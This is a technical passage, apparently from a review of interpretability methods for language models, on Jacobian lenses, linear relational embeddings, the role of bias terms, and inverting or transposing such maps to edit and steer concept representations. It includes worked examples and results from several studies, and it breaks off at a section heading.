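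None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along v, so a direction can be prominent in the lens whether it accounts for very little of the variance or nearly all of it. This is consistent with the 10% figure but doesn't predict it.

### A test where the answer is known

To test whether the factors explain a trained network, Ostrow and colleagues built a task that let them set each factor separately. Three hidden states each move around a ring of two or eight positions. At every step, a state either follows its usual motion or jumps to a random position. Some tokens reveal where the states are, and the rest are blank, so predicting the next token requires remembering and updating the states. The task is a hidden Markov model, a process whose states an observer can only infer from its outputs.

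The best possible predictor for this task is a Bayes filter, whose Jacobian can be worked out by hand. Let r be the average fraction of a state's effect that survives from one position to the next, and θ the angle the state moves around its ring at each step. Other things being equal, the state's weight in the lens is proportional to 1/|1 − re^(iθ)|. With r = 0.8, a state that stays still gets nine times the weight of one that jumps to the opposite side at every step, because the jumping state's effects nearly cancel.

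They then trained transformers with two layers and 128 entries per activation on the task and checked whether the lens ranked the states in the predicted order.

| What they varied | Settings | Result in the transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, through the chance that a state follows its usual motion | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | Predicted order in every training run |
| Lag coherence, through speed around a ring of eight | 0, 2, 4 steps | Predicted order in every run at the first layer, and in all but one at the second |
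| Context coherence, through how consistently tokens show the true state | 0, 0.75, 1 | Predicted order, but noisier |

In the context test, the measured coherences of the three states were closer together than the theory predicts. The state with a predicted context coherence of 0 measured much higher, and the more coherent states measured lower than predicted. Ostrow and colleagues take the high value as a possible sign that transformers are biased towards processing that works the same way in every context. The theory also predicts the setting at which two states swap places in the ranking. This prediction was exact for the Bayes filter and off by up to about 0.07 for the transformers.

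These are good results for a theory with so few assumptions, but the task is simple and its states are independent by design. The group did not measure the three factors in a real language model, so we don't yet know whether they explain which concepts appear in such a model's lens.

### A few position pairs carry most of the effect

Yan and colleagues looked at which pairs of positions contribute most to the average. They define the energy of a pair as the squared size of its Jacobian. Total energy is highest in early layers and falls towards the output. In each layer, a small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the energy, and this concentration increases with depth.

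The strongest pairs follow two patterns. Some link a position to itself or a close neighbour, which helps predict the next token. Others involve source positions that affect many later ones, or target positions that depend on many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues suspect that the remaining pairs mostly add noise, so they tried building the lens from the highest-energy pairs alone.

They tested this on Qwen3-8B, using 200 texts to build each lens and six kinds of task, including arithmetic, rhyming and multi-step questions. One measure is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last, at which the true next token ranks first in the readout. They call the other a recall rate, but it is the number of combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept is among the top ten tokens.

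| Pairs kept | Layers showing the next token | Places showing an intermediate concept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Top 50% | 0.98 | 18.60 |
| Top 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Top 10% | 1.00 | 22.00 |
| Top 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| All except same position | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Keeping the top 10% or 20% raised the concept count by about 18%. Multilingual tasks accounted for about two fifths of the gain at 20%. On multi-step questions, where intermediate concepts matter most, the filtered lenses did slightly worse than the full one (16.35 and 15.78, compared with 16.58). Yan and colleagues give no error bars, so small differences like these may be due to chance.

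Leaving out the same-position pairs lowered both scores, so the results don't support the clean split they had expected, in which same-position pairs account for next-token prediction and the other pairs for intermediate concepts. The lens made from the strongest 1% of pairs scores much like the one made from same-position pairs, perhaps because the identity part puts many same-position pairs among the strongest.

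### Interventions on open models

*JLence* repeated several of Anthropic's interventions on models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Swapping the readout directions of "France" and "China" across the middle layers changed the answers to four questions together. In Gemma-2-9B, the answer for the capital changed from Paris to Beijing, the language from French to Mandarin, the continent from Europe to Asia, and the currency from the euro to the renminbi.

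Replacing "France" with "China" should not change answers about Germany. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of "Beijing" as Germany's capital stayed at about 0.005, but in Gemma-2-9B it rose to 0.72. The edit in Gemma effectively replaces any European country with China, so the direction for "France" must overlap heavily with those for its neighbours.

*JLence* did not reproduce Anthropic's finding that removing the J-space harms complex reasoning while leaving simpler abilities largely intact. It removed 40 directions taken from the lens in Gemma-2-9B and compared the damage with that from removing 40 random directions.

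| Directions removed | Drop in multi-step reasoning | Drop in simpler abilities |
|---|---|---|
| From the lens | 35.6% | 17.4% |
| Random | 31.8% | 42.9% |

The developer concludes that the damage isn't selective, because reasoning suffered almost equally in both cases. The table could also suggest that it is selective, since only the lens directions harmed reasoning more than the simpler abilities. The 40 directions came from a singular value decomposition and stayed the same for every input, whereas Gurnee and colleagues choose token directions separately for each activation. The result therefore doesn't directly contradict theirs.

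### Carrying a concept between layers by its tokens

Because every layer has its own readout direction for each token, the lens can be used to translate concepts between layers without a map from one to the other. In Qwen3-8B, Wu and colleagues express an activation at layer 28 as a sparse mixture of that layer's token directions, then apply the same weights to the token directions of layer 12. This moves the concept to an earlier layer without inverting a matrix. They repeat the process up to eight times before the model answers, so that the model can reason in steps without writing them out.

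Their method averaged 47.9% on eight benchmarks without further training of this interface, compared with 47.5% for the best competing method that reasons in hidden activations. Both averages have a spread of about 1.1 points, so they are not clearly different. In a separate comparison, replacing the shared token weights with a trained adapter between the two layers lowered accuracy from 53.9% to 51.5%.

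So the token weights carry useful information from one layer to another. But benchmark scores are indirect evidence, and they don't show whether any particular concept is preserved. The method also loses the part of the activation that a sparse mixture of tokens can't represent, which was at least 90% of the variance in Anthropic's measurements.

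## What does the bias term do, and when can it be left out?

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by a matrix and has no bias term. The tuned lens trains a constant bias vector b together with its matrix, and an LRE computes b from the same Jacobians that give its matrix W. These choices are partly compatible because b affects only some uses of a map.

### Where the constant cancels

Adding a concept vector v to an activation h changes the prediction by Wv, regardless of the bias b. The bias also cancels in the edits Hernandez and colleagues use to test causality, because they apply the inverse of W to the difference between two object activations, both of which contain b.

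Readouts are less simple. A token with readout direction u gets the score

u · (Wh + b) = (Wᵀu) · h + u · b

The last term is a fixed number for each token. It cancels when comparing one token's scores at two activations, but it can change which token ranks first at a single activation. For example, the earlier matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) maps the activation h = (1, 0) to Wh = (3, 4). If one token's score is the first coordinate and another's is the second, the second token ranks first, 4 to 3. Adding b = (2, 0) puts the first token ahead, 5 to 4, and raises its score by the same 2 at every other activation.

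| What one computes | Does b matter? |
|---|---|
| The effect of adding a concept vector | No |
| An edit that replaces one object with another | No |
| One token's score at two activations | No, before normalisation |
| The ranking of tokens at one activation | Yes |
| The whole target activation | Yes |
| A concept vector from a single object's activation | Yes |

The third row needs its qualification because the final normalisation divides by the size of Wh + b, which depends on b.

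The tuned lens has to match the model's whole output distribution, including how common each token is. A trained bias b can correct a fixed preference for certain tokens, such as the one that distorts the logit lens in GPT-Neo. The Jacobian lens is meant to show what a particular activation contributes, and a constant term would add the same words to every readout.

### Two ways to leave it out

With the least-squares constant ȳ − Wh̄, where h̄ and ȳ are the average source and target activations, the map becomes

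Wh + b = ȳ + W(h − h̄)

Removing b leaves Wh, while removing ȳ leaves W(h − h̄). The second is still an affine map, with bias −Wh̄, and it measures only how an activation differs from the average. The Jacobian lens uses Wh, so its output always includes the constant Wh̄, which raises the scores of the tokens it decodes to, even though the lens has no bias term.

The b of an LRE can differ from ȳ − Wh̄ because Hernandez and colleagues average the intercepts of the individual tangents. In the earlier example of F(s) = s², their method gave −5. Averaging the outputs, slopes and subjects separately gives 5 − 4 × 2 = −3 and needs no extra backward passes, so it looks like the better default.

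### Side effects of β and of the inverse

If we treat the Jacobian as constant across a relation, then b = ō − Ws̄, where s̄ and ō are the average subject and object activations. Two consequences follow from this by algebra rather than from measurement.

The first concerns the slope correction β, which compensates for slopes that are too small. Hernandez and colleagues multiply W by β and leave b as it was, which gives

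βWs + b = ō + βW(s − s̄) + (β − 1)Ws̄

The first two terms describe a steeper map that still sends the average subject to the average object. The third term shifts every prediction by the same amount. For example, if W is 2, b is 1 and the subjects average 5, the average prediction is 11. With β = 2.25 it becomes 23.5, and keeping it at 11 would require changing b to −11.5. Rohweder and colleagues adjust b this way. Without this adjustment, an improvement from β could come from the steeper slope, the shift or both.

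βWs + b and Ws + b/β decode to the same ranking of tokens because the final normalisation removes the length of its input. Setting β to 2.25 therefore has the same effect as leaving W unchanged and multiplying b by 0.44. As β grows, the prediction approaches that of W without b. Faithfulness on GPT-J peaked near β = 2.25, which suggests that the map works best when b is scaled down but not removed.

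The second consequence concerns concept vectors. Chanin and colleagues obtain an LRC by subtracting b from an object's activation o and applying the truncated pseudo-inverse W†. Substituting for b gives

W†(o − b) = W†(o − ō) + W†Ws̄

The product W†W projects a vector onto the source directions that the inverse retains. Every concept vector of the relation therefore contains the projection of the average subject. The vectors for "located in France" and "located in Japan" share this component, although it has nothing to do with either country.

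This makes the concepts of a relation look more alike than they are. If two vectors have perpendicular specific parts of length 1, and a shared part of length 2 perpendicular to both, their cosine similarity is 0.8 instead of 0. The shared part adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect a classifier that picks the country with the largest dot product, unless one first rescales the vectors to equal length. Swapping one concept for another also cancels the shared part, but adding a single concept vector also pushes the activation towards the average subject. Inverting o − ō would avoid the problem, while inverting o alone would replace the shared part with a different one, W†ō.

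### How well the matrix does alone

Xia and Kalita also measured how much of an LRE's faithfulness on the Bigger Analogy Test Set comes from W. For each new subject s, they decoded three predictions: the full map βWs + b, Ws alone, and s + b, which omits W. In GPT-J, they took s from layers 3 to 9 and averaged the best layer's score over four runs. They used β = 7, the best value for this dataset, which by the argument above already reduces b to a seventh of its weight.

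They also tested Llama-7b in eight languages: Czech, French, German, Hungarian, Portuguese, Serbian, Swedish and Turkish. Unlike English, Hungarian and Turkish build words by stringing many suffixes together. For each language, they tested one relation between word forms (singular to plural) and one between a thing and its colour. The plural scores in the table cover German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese.

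| Relations | Model | W alone | Full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 relations between English word forms | GPT-J | 90% | 95% |
| Other English relations | GPT-J | 40% | 61% |
| Plurals in four other languages | Llama-7b | 56% | 68% |
| Colours of things | Llama-7b | 19% | 70% |

For English word forms, leaving out the bias term b reduces performance only slightly. Xia and Kalita conclude that the same holds across types of language, but the maps with and without b differ by 12 points on plurals, so the evidence that they are equivalent is weak.

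On colours, s + b scored 45%, much better than W alone. One likely reason is that colours come from a short list, and a constant vector can favour all of them. Nearly every noun has a different plural, so the prediction has to come from the subject. This explanation also fits prefix relations, which gained more from b than most other word forms did. In the relation that adds "un" to an adjective, the correct answers begin with only seven different tokens.

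Some of W's success on word forms may just be copying. Xia and Kalita counted how often W's top prediction was the full correct form and how often it was only the stem.

| Relation | Full form | Stem only | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun to plural | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb to noun in "-tion" | 23 | 11 | 9 |
| Adjective to noun in "-ness" | 7 | 35 | 6 |

The paper describes a consistent preference for full forms, but the counts for "-ness" show the opposite. Faithfulness is measured only on the first token, so when the tokenizer splits a word after its stem, predicting the stem counts as a match. This problem doesn't affect the plural results, since all 42 predictions were full forms.

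In relations where W alone does badly, s + b tends to do well, and so does the translation baseline, which adds the average difference between object and subject. Xia and Kalita report that b and this average difference point in similar directions, which would explain the similar results. They also projected predictions for the relation between an animal and its young onto a plane, and concluded that b accounts for most of the movement while W arranges the predictions correctly. However, b is one axis of that plane, so the projection exaggerates how much of the movement comes from b.

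### The bias and the question asked

If b can favour a whole list of answers, it might also determine which property of a subject the map outputs. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for this in vision-language models, which turn an image into a series of vectors called visual tokens and then use a language model to answer questions about them.

They estimate one map per question, such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?" An object usually covers several visual tokens, so they average these into one vector v. They assume that the background doesn't influence the answer and that every token of the object contributes equally. For each image, they compute the Jacobian of the activation from which the model answers, with respect to v. Averaging over images gives a slope J, an average object v̄ and an average output ȳ, and the map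 is

ȳ + J(v − v̄)

The main experiments used Qwen3-VL-4B, with 16 images for each of four concepts per question. For open questions, the target was the second-to-last layer, because inputs that lead to the same word have almost identical activations at the last layer, which makes the Jacobians noisy. Moving the target back one layer raised accuracy on the four concepts from 61.9% to 75.5%, averaged over colour, material, shape and activity.

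The bias term, ȳ, made "blue" about 33 times as probable as "red", and "gray" 49 times as probable as "silver", before the object had any influence. The part that depended on the object was too weak to outweigh this. Without ȳ, however, the map sometimes produced "taxi" instead of the colour of a yellow taxi, or produced the right answer in Chinese.

They therefore use ȳ as a gate. They decode it into tokens, keep the 200 with the highest scores (5,000 for names of objects), and use J(v − v̄) to choose among those. The table shows how often each version gave the same next token as the model. "New" means the concept was not among the four used to estimate the map.

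| Version | Attributes, same four concepts | Attributes, new concepts | Names, same four concepts | Names, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J(v − v̄) | 13.3% | 14.7% | 16.3% | 24.2% |
| With ȳ added | 35.9% | 7.4% | 13.5% | 1.2% |
| With ȳ as a gate | 32.1% | 30.3% | 28.4% | 38.2% |

Adding ȳ helps with attributes that appear in the estimation images but hurts with new ones, because it shifts results toward the answers it was averaged from. Like ȳ, the gate restricts answers to colour words, but it doesn't favour particular colours. For yes-or-no questions, which have no list of words to select, adding ȳ reduced agreement from 76.0% to 63.4%.

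The clearest example of what ȳ contains comes from an accidentally ambiguous question. De Senneville and colleagues asked "What state is this in?", meaning open, empty or wet, but the model treated it as a question about geography. California, Texas and Florida were among the ten tokens that ȳ promoted most, and the gated map output "Hawaii" for some objects. With a clearer question, the US states disappeared from the gate. However, the gate can't separate two meanings of one token. When the task was to name an object, the gated map output "orange" for 20% of orange-coloured objects that weren't oranges, compared with 4% for the model.

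ȳ is the average of activations that produce colour words, so it isn't surprising that it decodes to colours. Testing whether J also depends on the question is more informative. De Senneville and colleagues first looked at the participation ratio of J for each question.

| Question | Participation ratio of J |
|---|---|
| Colour | 79 |
| Material | 107 |
| Shape | 12 |
| Activity | 100 |
| Object name | 98 |

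They consider these ratios high and infer that J lets unrelated attributes through, so something else must select the right one. The ratio for shape fits this explanation less well. Ostrow and colleagues showed that averaging can raise the ratio, so each image's own Jacobian may have fewer strong channels than the average does. The ratio also doesn't show what the channels carry.

In the transfer tests, De Senneville and colleagues estimated J with one question and used it to answer another, choosing only among possible answers to the second question. This restriction takes the place of ȳ, so the tests measure how well J separates the answers. Every J scored well above chance on every other question. But using a J from another question lowered accuracy on activities and object names by up to 28 points, and the matching J was always best for new concepts. A gap remained even when all the matrices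 were estimated from the same 64 objects and only the question differed. So J also depends partly on the question, and ȳ alone doesn't select the attribute.

Steering an answer doesn't involve ȳ. Changing "yellow" to "pink" means multiplying the difference between the two tokens' readout directions by the transpose of J and adding a scaled copy of the result to the object's visual tokens. This changed the answer to the intended colour in 83.5% of cases, compared with 57.0% for a linear classifier trained on 16 times as many images. For colours outside the estimation images, steering succeeded in 25.2% of cases.

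### A matrix that needs no bias at one input

An ordinary tangent needs a bias term because a function's slope times its input rarely equals its output. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, removes the need for one by changing the derivative. Many steps in a transformer multiply the input by a factor that depends on the input. Golden treats that factor as a constant when differentiating, and the resulting "detached" Jacobian times the input equals the output exactly.

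Golden freezes a factor in each of the three kinds of nonlinear step. In normalisation, the factor is the size by which the step divides its input. In attention, it is the set of weights that determine how much each token contributes. In a feed-forward layer, it is part of the activation function. Swish, for instance, multiplies x by an S-shaped factor σ(x). At x = 2, σ is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. With σ frozen, the slope is 0.881, and 0.881 × 2 gives the output without a bias. The ordinary slope is 1.091, and 1.091 × 2 is 2.182, so the tangent needs a bias of −0.420 to match the output.

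Normalisation shows how much the split between slope and bias depends on the choice of derivative. Suppose a step divides a vector s by its length. Making s longer doesn't change the output, so the ordinary Jacobian times s is zero, and the tangent's bias term is the entire output. If the length is instead frozen, meaning it is treated as a constant when differentiating, the matrix produces the entire output and the bias is zero. The R-lens freezes the same kind of factor, but averages over many texts.

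The method requires layers without bias terms. The derivative of a constant is zero, so the matrix omits the bias. For example, if a layer computes 3x + 1, its slope is 3 with or without freezing, and multiplying that slope by an input of 2 gives 6 instead of 7. Many current language models, including Llama 3, have no bias terms in their linear layers. Networks that use the ReLU activation function and have no bias terms don't need freezing. Arcadia Science used such networks to predict an organism's traits from its genes, and the networks' ordinary Jacobians reproduced the output almost to machine precision.

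In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden computes one matrix for each token of an input text, multiplies each matrix by its token's embedding, and adds up the products. The error of this sum relative to the model's output was about 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic, 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit, and, for Qwen 3 14B, 10⁻¹⁴ in 64-bit. The error shrinks as numerical precision increases, as one would expect if rounding were its only source. The ordinary Jacobian, used without a bias term, did not come close to reproducing the output.

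The matrices hold only for one input because their factors are frozen at the values for that input. In the Swish example, the true value at x = 1 is 0.731. The frozen slope predicts 0.881, while the ordinary tangent with its bias is closer at 0.671. Golden notes that the matrices differ for every text and change drastically even a short distance from the input.

Reproducing one output is also a weak requirement, since many matrices send a given vector to a given result. Feed-forward layers in Llama 3 multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, and Golden freezes one of them. Freezing most of the other one instead would give a different matrix with the same output. Even at the original input, a detached Jacobian doesn't give the effect of a small change. For Swish at x = 2, the detached Jacobian is 0.881, but the output actually changes at a rate of 1.091 per unit of input. Multiplying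 a concept vector by the detached Jacobian therefore doesn't predict what adding the concept would do.

The spectra are very uneven. Golden measures this with stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. At 1.06, the largest squared singular value makes up about 94% of the sum. A matrix with that stable rank has a participation ratio of at most 1.12. The vision-language maps have far higher ratios, from 12 to 107, but those maps are averages of ordinary Jacobians over many images. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of the map from the input to a given layer falls steadily with depth.

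Golden also applies a matrix to text other than the text it came from. Golden computed a detached Jacobian from a middle layer for "The Golden Gate" and used it to replace part of the activation for "Here is a painting of the", which Qwen 3 8B then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden presents this as evidence that the matrix captures meaning. But a matrix with one dominant channel maps most inputs to nearly the same direction, so applying it may have much the same effect as adding a fixed vector. Golden gives only three examples of this steering, one per model, and doesn't compare them with adding a fixed vector.

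## How is the map inverted to recover a concept vector?

To recover a concept vector at an earlier layer, researchers invert the map to find the change at that source layer that would produce a given change at the target layer. This is simple algebra when the map is exact. But when the matrix is estimated from a real network, its exact inverse can return mostly amplified error, so researchers usually use an approximate inverse.

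### From a new object to an edit

Hernandez and colleagues derive their edit from two facts under one relation. GPT-J continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", and with Cat Stevens as the subject it outputs "guitar". Let s and s′ be the two subject activations, and o and o′ the two object activations. If one affine map describes both facts, then

o = Ws + b

o′ = Ws′ + b

Subtracting the first line from the second removes b and leaves o′ − o = W(s′ − s). Multiplying by the inverse of W gives the edit:

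Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Adding Δs to the activation at "Miles Davis" should make the model output "guitar". The formula omits the slope correction β, which Hernandez and colleagues leave out of all their edits.

In an exactly affine network with an invertible W, Δs equals s′ − s, so the edited activation is the one for Cat Stevens. Hernandez and colleagues already have s′, because they run the model on Cat Stevens to get o′. They could have substituted s′ for s directly, but they invert the map to test it.

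### Why small singular values take over

A real network adds a nonlinear error ε(s) to the affine prediction. The same algebra then gives

W⁻¹(o′ − o) = (s′ − s) + W⁻¹(ε(s′) − ε(s))

The first term is the change we want, and the second is error that has passed through the inverse. The inverse divides by the singular values, so the second term can become very large when some of them are small. An error of 0.1 becomes 0.05 along an output direction with singular value σ = 2, but 10 along one with σ = 0.01.

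W shrinks a wanted source change of 1 along the weak direction to 0.01 at the target, and dividing by 0.01 restores it to 1. W did not shrink the error, so the same division makes the error 100 times larger.

Errors in the estimate of W make this worse. If the estimate is off by up to 0.01 in some direction, a singular value estimated at 0.01 could actually be anything from 0 to 0.02. The inverse might then need to multiply by 50 or by any larger number.

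For example, suppose W is a diagonal matrix with entries 2, 1 and 0.01, and the true source change is (1, 1, 0). The correct output change is (2, 1, 0), but suppose we observe (2, 1, 0.1). The error is less than 5% of the correct change's length, yet the full inverse returns (1, 1, 10). This vector's cosine similarity with the true source change is only 0.14, so it points almost entirely in the wrong direction.

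### Truncation and damping

The truncated pseudo-inverse W† keeps only the r largest singular values. If uᵢ and vᵢ are the output and input directions that belong to σᵢ, then

W† = v₁u₁ᵀ/σ₁ + v₂u₂ᵀ/σ₂ + … + vᵣuᵣᵀ/σᵣ

It discards anything in the output outside the first r output directions and can only return combinations of the first r input directions. In the example, r = 2 removes the error and gives exactly (1, 1, 0). Using r = 1 gives (1, 0, 0), which loses half of the concept along with the error.

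The truncation rank r also determines how much of the subject the edit replaces. In an exactly affine network, W†(o′ − o) is the projection of s′ − s onto the r retained input directions, so the edited activation matches Cat Stevens's activation along those directions and Miles Davis's along all the others.

Ridge damping weakens the small singular values gradually instead of cutting them off. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) applies it to a humanoid robot's controller, whose Jacobian relates 256 internal command values to 29 joint targets and may respond only weakly in some directions. In the notation used here, the damped edit is

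Δs = (WᵀW + λ²I)⁻¹Wᵀ(o′ − o)

Damping multiplies each component of the output change by σ/(σ² + λ²) instead of 1/σ. Where σ is much larger than λ, the two factors are nearly equal. Where σ equals λ, damping halves the result, and where σ is well below λ, it removes nearly all of it. No error can grow by more than a factor of 1/(2λ).

| Method | Recovered change | Cosine with the true change |
|---|---|---|
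| Full inverse | (1, 1, 10) | 0.14 |
| Truncated, r = 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Truncated, r = 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.71 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | (1.00, 1.00, 5.00) | 0.27 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | (1.00, 0.99, 0.10) | 0.998 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (0.80, 0.50, 0.001) | 0.97 |
| Transpose | (4, 1, 0.001) | 0.86 |

Truncation works better here only because the true change has no component along the weak direction and we chose r knowing that. It suits a matrix with a clear gap between useful and useless singular values. Without such a gap, any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and ridge damping is less sensitive to the exact setting. Ridge damping is the best linear method if true changes have the same typical size in every source direction and errors have the same typical size in every target direction, with λ equal to the size of the errors divided by the size of the changes. Real activations don't satisfy these conditions.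 Hernandez and colleagues and Chanin and colleagues all use truncation.

With enough recorded activations, one could avoid the inversion by regressing the source activation on the target activation, but this gives a different answer from inverting the forward map. In one dimension, the forward and backward slopes multiply to the squared correlation. With a correlation of 0.5 and a forward slope of 1, the backward slope is therefore 0.25, while inverting the forward slope gives 1. The backward regression predicts the average source activation for a given target, so it is a sensible way to estimate an unseen source activation. But if the forward slope measures the causal effect of the source on the target, an edit to the source calculated with the backward slope would be four times too small.

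### Inverse or transpose?

The transpose, in the last row of the table, multiplies by the singular values, while the inverse divides by them. The transpose can't blow up errors, so it does much better than the full inverse in the example. But it exaggerates the strong directions, and reducing the error in the data would not correct that. Ridge damping lies between the two. It is close to the pseudo-inverse when λ is tiny and points the same way as the transpose when λ is very large.

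The pseudo-inverse gives the input change that produces a given output change, while the transpose gives the input direction that a given output is most sensitive to. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) describes the token directions of the Jacobian lens in terms of this sensitivity.

A step that raises one output strongly may change other outputs too. *Spectral Steering* (2026), a paper on image generators, gives the output change from a step along Jᵀd as JJᵀd, where d is the requested change. JJᵀd may not point in the same direction as d. In the example, the transpose's step of (4, 1, 0.001) changes the first output by 8 and the second by 1, although the requested changes were 2 and 1, and a smaller step keeps the ratio at 8 to 1.

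In a language model, these unrequested changes affect the scores of other tokens. Murphy and Brostow show that when one steers along the direction for "dog", the expected rise in any other token's score is proportional to the dot product of the two tokens' directions. The score for "puppy" should therefore rise more than the score for "carburetor". Someone who wants the model to talk about dogs may welcome this, but someone who wants to reproduce a particular target activation would not.

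The pseudo-inverse and the transpose of W give the same direction when the requested change involves only output directions with equal singular values. This holds for every request if W is a rotation with a uniform stretch, and for any W if the request lies along one of its output directions.

They also agree when only one readout has to change. Suppose the aim is to raise q · s by 1. The matrix to invert is then the single row qᵀ, and its pseudo-inverse is q/‖q‖², which is parallel to q. The choice matters when the effect on other outputs also matters. *FishBack* (2026) treats this case for transformers by looking for the activation change that raises a concept's readout by a fixed amount while disturbing the model's prediction as little as possible. If a matrix G measures the disturbance, the best direction is G†q, where G† is the pseudo-inverse of G. For instance, if q is (1, 1) and steps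 along the first coordinate disturb the prediction four times as much as steps along the second, the best direction is (0.25, 1).

The transpose also depends on the units used to measure the activations. Suppose we measure the first source coordinate of the example in units ten times smaller, so that W has entries 0.2, 1 and 0.01. The full inverse still describes the same change in the activation. The transpose now gives (0.4, 1, 0.001), which is (0.04, 1, 0.001) in the old units, instead of (4, 1, 0.001). Truncation and damping also depend on the units, because singular values do. Murphy and Brostow argue that the units in a transformer are not arbitrary, since each layer first divides the activation by its length, and only rotations and uniform rescaling preserve that step.

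They also find that a rotation approximates the map between different language models well. They fitted one to the token directions of 6,000 words and used it to map the directions of 300 other words into a second model. In the middle layers, the resulting side effects correlated at 0.78 with those of the second model's own directions, compared with 0.85 for a map from ridge regression. For a rotation, transposing and inverting are the same operation. But these maps connect two models at similar depths, so they don't show that transposing instead of inverting is harmless between distant layers of one model.

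*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the transpose to get token directions, but swaps one concept for another with the pseudo-inverse V† of a matrix V, whose two columns are the directions for the old and new concepts. For example, if these directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 0) contains only the first concept. Its dot products with the two directions are 2 and 1.2, so the second concept appears to be present too. Multiplying the activation by V† gives the correct amounts, 2 and 0. Exchanging these amounts gives the new activation (1.2, 1.6). The swap would leave any component at right angles to both directions unchanged.

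This pseudo-inverse involves only two vectors, so it is usually stable, and it doesn't require inverting the Jacobian itself. De Senneville and colleagues successfully steered a vision-language model with the transpose alone. Neither Hernandez and colleagues nor Chanin and colleagues compare their edits with ones made using the transpose, so it is unclear how much the inversion contributes to their results.

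### Causal edits on GPT-J

At the best layer and rank for each relation, Hernandez and colleagues' edits made the intended object the model's top prediction 81% of the time, averaged over relations. They compared the edit with three ways of replacing s outright:

- with s′, the activation of a subject that really has the new object (the "oracle")
- with o′, the object activation
- with the row of the unembedding matrix for the new object's token

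If the affine map is good, the edit should do about as well as the oracle. The other two replacements are controls for whether the edit simply writes the answer into the subject's position. For the relations plotted, the edit's score rose and fell with the oracle's from layer to layer and differed from the scores of the two controls.

Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the map can reliably recover s′. Their experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that the edit has the same effect on the next token as s′. Two quite different activations can both make the model predict "guitar", so comparing s + Δs with s′ directly would be a better test of whether the edit recovers the concept vector itself.

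GPT-J usually wrote fluent text after an edit. It continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band", and "Siri was created by" with Google and a mention of Google Maps. It answered "walked" when asked for the past tense of "close". The causality score doesn't measure whether Miles Davis kept his other attributes.

Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost all relations. The table shows the range over three or four wordings of each prompt, or two for superlatives.

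| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 0.92–0.93 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Country's capital | 0.84–0.87 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Person's sport | 0.78–0.81 | 0.90 |
| Person's occupation | 0.41–0.46 | 0.55–0.58 |

Hernandez and colleagues take this to mean that an imperfect map can still be good enough for editing. Faithfulness is also a harder test, because the map has to predict the right object from the subject alone, whereas an edit starts from a real activation of the new object. The layers after the edit may also correct an activation that is only roughly right. Hernandez and colleagues also chose the layer and rank for each relation to maximise causality.

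Across relations, faithfulness and causality correlated at 0.84 in GPT-J, 0.85 in GPT-2-XL and 0.83 in LLaMA-13B. This is evidence that the maps describe something the models use. The GPT-J figure is somewhat inflated because Hernandez and colleagues chose β to maximise this correlation. When they selected layers and ranks for faithfulness instead, the correlation fell to 0.74.

They attribute part of that drop to the depth of the edit. Faithfulness often stays high in layers where causality has already fallen. By layer 15, for example, attention has passed information about the original subject to later tokens. The oracle also weakens at similar depths, so the problem seems to come from editing a single activation rather than from the inverse.

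### The recipe for a linear relational concept

Chanin and colleagues compute one vector per object, called a linear relational concept (LRC), that they can use for any subject. An edit, by contrast, replaces one object with another.

1. Collect prompts for the relation, spread as evenly as possible over its objects, and keep only those the model answers correctly. The main experiments use 20 prompts per map.
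2. Choose a source layer and a target layer before the last. In Llama2-7b these are layers 17 and 21, and in GPT-J layers 14 and 20.
3. For each prompt, average the target activations over all tokens of the object, and compute the Jacobian of this average with respect to the activation at the subject's last token. Averaging the slopes and biases over prompts gives W and b.
4. Compute the truncated pseudo-inverse W†, with r = 192.
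5. For each object, calculate W†(o − b) for every training prompt with that object, and average the results.
6. Divide the average by its length.

Averaging over tokens lets the method distinguish objects that begin with the same token. The target layer can be early because the method never decodes the map's output into words, so it doesn't need the layer that feeds the unembedding matrix. An earlier target also shortens the stretch of network that W has to approximate. Since W† is linear, averaging the object activations first and inverting once would give the same result. Dividing by the length in the last step makes β irrelevant, because multiplying W by a constant changes only the length of the result. Subtracting b leaves a component shared by all of a relation's vectors, as shown above, and dividing by the length doesn't remove it.

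Each object needs at least two subjects, one for training and another for testing, so Chanin and colleagues had to leave out one-to-one relations such as countries and their capitals.

Because the vectors all have length 1, they contain no information about how large an edit should be. To change "France" to "Germany", Chanin and colleagues subtract the first vector, add the second, and scale both to a fixed share of the activation's length: 7.5% in Llama2-7b and 5% in GPT-J. They found these values by trying many. (In restating the earlier edit, the paper prints o − o′ where the derivation gives o′ − o, but the formula for its own edits has the right order.)

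They apply this edit at every layer so that later tokens can't pick up the original subject from an unedited layer. However, they compute the vector at one source layer and add the same direction everywhere, which assumes that a concept keeps roughly the same direction throughout the network. Estimating a map between layers was supposed to avoid that assumption. The edits work well anyway, perhaps because the direction is close enough in the layers that matter most for the answer.

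### When a full inverse is enough

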